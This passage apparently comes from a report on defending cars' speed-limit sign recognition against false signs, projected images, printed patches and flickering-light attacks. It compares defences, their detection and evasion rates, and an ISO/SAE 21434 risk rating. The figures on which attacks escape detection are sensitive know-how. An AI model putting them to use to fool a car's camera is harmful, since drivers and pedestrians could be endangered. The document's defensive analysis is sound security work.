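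In their 2022 study of printed advertisements, Nassi and colleagues suggest sensors that measure depth directly, such as lidar, which uses laser light. They concede that a fake metal sign would still pass. A second sensor helps only if the software uses it to check the sign. The Tesla in the phantom experiments braked for a projected pedestrian even though it had radar and ultrasonic sensors.

### Agreement between pictures

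A crude attack often makes the reading jump from one picture to the next, and software can measure this as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of recent pictures in which the classifier gave label i. If the classifier reads all 45 of the latest pictures as 50, H is 0. If it reads 30 of them as 80 and 15 as 50, H is about 0.92. The software raises an alarm when H exceeds a threshold.

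Guo and colleagues tested this check against their flickering light, which they designed to give the same wrong reading in picture after picture. They estimated its false alarms from simulated sequences of readings with no attack.

| False alarms without an attack | Attacks that escaped detection |
|---|---|
| Under 0.2% | 73% |
| 5.3% | 30% |
| 19.5% | 13% |

These results are for the stronger version of the attack, which needs a sensor clipped to the power cable of the victim's camera. A version that needs no access to the car escaped detection in 56% of cases when the false alarm rate was 0.2%, and in 4% when it was 15%. Simpler flicker attacks hardly ever escaped. The check can therefore stop simple attacks with few false alarms, but stopping more sophisticated ones means doubting many genuine signs.

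At 30 pictures a second, 45 pictures take 1.5 seconds. The EU rules require recognition of signs that stay in clear view for only one second, so a manufacturer would have to use a shorter window, which would contain less evidence. The check must also come before the car stores a sign in memory, since *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* found that a single successful detection can be enough to make the car display a false sign.

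Checking that readings agree across images does not help when the classifier reads a false sign correctly. A fake metal 80 sign gives the same reading in every image, and so does a speed-limit sticker on a lorry.

### Removing a suspicious pattern or repairing the sign

Ma and colleagues measured the conflict between security and usefulness most directly, by testing published defences against their own printed patterns, which detectors mistake for signs. NAPGuard uses an extra detector to find and remove suspicious patches. The car's detector still found 97% of genuine signs, but 83% of attacks succeeded, about as many as without any defence. NutNet looks for areas that differ from ordinary pictures. It cut the attack success rate to 44%, but the car's detector then found only 4% of genuine signs, or about 40 of the 990 in the earlier example.

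Simple processing of the whole picture, such as blurring or compression, also stopped only some attacks. ContraNet, which checks whether a picture's content fits its label, caught the patterns without text but missed examples with text. Ma and colleagues recommend making detectors rely more on text. For speed limits, this would force an attacker to include something close to a legible number, which a driver could also notice.

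Ji and colleagues write that defences based on optical properties greatly weaken attacks that use light. They were promoting stickers as an alternative, but the results for GhostBusters and the stripe detector support their claim. Printed patterns are harder to filter because ink on a board reflects light just as a sign does.

Repairing a suspicious sign instead of rejecting it partly avoids the conflict between blocking attacks and keeping genuine signs. When the stripe detector raises an alarm, Guo and colleagues pass the picture to a second network that removes the stripes, and the classifier then processes the result. The classifier correctly identified 70.8% of the repaired signs and all of the undisturbed signs put through the same process. A false alarm therefore adds a delay of about 17 milliseconds but does not cause a genuine sign to be rejected.

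In test drives under attack, the full defence kept misreadings below 20% of pictures in only about half of the runs. It also requires a genuine sign underneath the interference, so it cannot help against a sign that should not be there.

### Reports from other cars

A server can collect sign readings from many cars and require several matching reports before it confirms a new sign. Suppose it requires three, and one car in five sends reports. Three reports would take about a minute on average to arrive from a motorway with 20,000 cars a day, but nearly two hours from a country road with 200. If cars did not display the sign until the server confirmed it, the first drivers past the roadworks would get no benefit from their cameras.

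Reports from other cars work well against a drone that projects a sign for one victim, because the other cars don't detect the sign. They can also reveal that a sign has gone. But the same printed pattern or fake metal sign may fool every car with a similar camera, and their matching reports would make the false limit look more reliable. Nassi and colleagues add that a shared database depends on an internet connection, and that attackers could feed it false reports or fake satellite positions.

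### Signed messages from road operators

A digital signature can show that a limit came from the road operator. The operator's computer creates the signature from the message and a secret key, and the car checks it with a matching public key that a trusted authority has certified as the operator's. If anyone changes a 60 to an 80 on the way, the check fails. The message should also contain the place, direction, and start and end times, so that nobody can record a genuine message and replay it elsewhere. The end time would also help when a crew forgets to put up the sign that ends the restriction.

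The signature proves who sent the limit, but the limit can still be wrong. An operator can enter the wrong stretch of road, and a thief with the secret key can sign anything. Crews would also have to report every change as they move their signs. Cooperative intelligent transport systems (C-ITS), the European framework for messages between vehicles and roads, use signatures of this kind. However, van der Laan and colleagues list roadworks limits received through C-ITS among the topics that the EU rules on speed assistance do not define well enough.

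Nassi and colleagues propose a version without a radio link, in which each genuine sign carries a QR code with its content, location and authentication data. The car would ignore signs without a code. An attacker who moved a coded sign to another street would also have to fake the car's satellite position. But crews would need a new code for every site, and the car would ignore any genuine roadworks sign without one. In an earlier paper, Nassi and colleagues conclude that vehicle communication might reduce the opportunities for projected-sign attacks without eliminating them.

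Reports and digitally signed messages are therefore best used as evidence that a sign is genuine. A car that counts their absence against a sign will reject genuine temporary signs on roads where nobody has reported the roadworks.

### One false sign under ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, gives a method for deciding how much defence a function needs. Manufacturers commonly use it for the risk assessment that UN Regulation 155 requires. The analyst identifies what needs protection, describes how an attack could cause damage, rates the impact and the ease of the attack, and combines the two ratings into a risk value. The manufacturer then avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk.

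Suppose someone puts a fake 80 sign on a post in a street where the limit is 30. The asset is the correctness of the perceived limit. In the damage scenario, a driver believes the display, passes a school at 50 and hits a child. Safety impact ratings follow the severity classes of ISO 26262, so a potentially fatal accident is "severe", the highest of four ratings.

One method in the standard rates ease of attack by adding points for five obstacles. The table compares the fake sign with the stronger flickering-light attack. The points come from the standard's example scale, but the choice of category in each row is a judgement.

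| Obstacle | Fake 80 sign | Flickering light with a sensor in the victim's car |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Layperson: 0 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 1 | 27 |
| Ease of attack | High | Very low |

If the impact is severe, the fake sign has a risk of 5 and the flickering light a risk of 2 on the standard's example scale from 1 to 5. If the manufacturer argues, as for C0, that drivers will always disregard a wrong number, the impact becomes negligible and the risk falls to 1, however easy the attack is. The points don't account for motive, so a high rating does not mean that anyone is likely to try the attack.

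A manufacturer can reasonably accept the risk of a fake metal sign, because the sign also deceives drivers who have no camera, and the display adds little to the harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to a sign flashed on a billboard, which would mislead almost no one without the display. A manufacturer with limited resources should therefore concentrate on false signs that the camera accepts but people overlook.

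### Stricter checks for higher limits

A display that only informs the driver justifies cheap software checks, such as requiring a sign to stay in view for half a second, as long as genuine temporary signs still get through. It hardly justifies a lidar sensor or a filter that rejects one genuine sign in twenty. Carlton and Eshete recommend a channel through which users can report incidents, and public warnings about serious risks until a fix is available. Their profile addresses automated cars, but both measures would suit a display, and neither can reject a sign.

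A car could also immediately accept unmapped signs that lower the limit and apply the filter only to signs above the mapped limit. Roadworks signs nearly always lower the limit, while the more dangerous false signs raise it. Suppose 900 of the 990 genuine signs lower the limit and 90 raise it, and 5 of the 10 false signs lower it and 5 raise it. The filter would then stop 4 or 5 false signs and reject 4 or 5 genuine ones, instead of the roughly 50 it would reject if applied to every sign. It would not check signs that restore the mapped limit after roadworks.

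This rule lets through false low limits, which mostly cause annoyance when they are only displayed. It may also delay a genuine increase that is not yet in the map. Rejecting such a sign outright would conflict with the EU principle that a real sign with a number takes precedence, so the filter should require more evidence before it discards anything.

If the perceived limit feeds speed control, errors in both directions matter more, because the car may act on them itself. The system can then require more evidence to act on a reading than to display it. For example, the car can show a new limit of 80 straight away but accelerate only after the map, the road operator or the driver confirms it. If the sign was genuine but has not been confirmed, the driver only has to press the accelerator. A false low limit needs a different response, such as easing off gently while the software checks for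 confirmation.

Such checks are still needed under existing rules for assisted driving. Van der Laan and colleagues summarise the UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, which support steering and speed control under the driver's supervision. The system must aim to determine the speed limit for its own lane and display it continuously, and it may not assist above the country's highest speed limit. In most of Europe, that cap would not block a false 80 km/h limit in a 30 km/h street, because 80 is below the national maximum.

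### Showing the driver the doubt

A display can pass an unresolved conflict to the driver, which automatic speed control cannot do. It might show "80 ?", or show both sources, such as "sign 80, map 30". The EU rules use the question mark for assumed limits, and a sign that the camera has read but the software doubts is arguably a different case. Showing both numbers also gives the driver more information. A driver who sees "sign 60, map 100" can look for cones, and one who sees "sign 80, map 30" in a residential street has a good reason to keep to 30.

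In the example with 1,000 signs, the filter flags about 58, and a display that shows both numbers loses none of the roughly 50 genuine ones. But drivers will learn that the sign is right in about 85% of conflicts, and may then believe it in the other 15% too. Applying the filter only to higher limits would make the warning rarer and, with the figures above, wrong only about half the time.

There is little evidence on whether drivers would understand such a display. The Leeds and New Zealand experiments showed drivers speed limits without any mark of doubt. The Munich simulator came closer, because its head-up display framed only the signs the system had recognised, but almost as many drivers corrected the error without this display as with it. A question mark may work better because drivers can see it, whereas in Munich they had to notice a missing frame. An experiment would have to measure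 driving speed as well as comprehension, since a driver can understand the question mark and still drive at the speed shown beside it.
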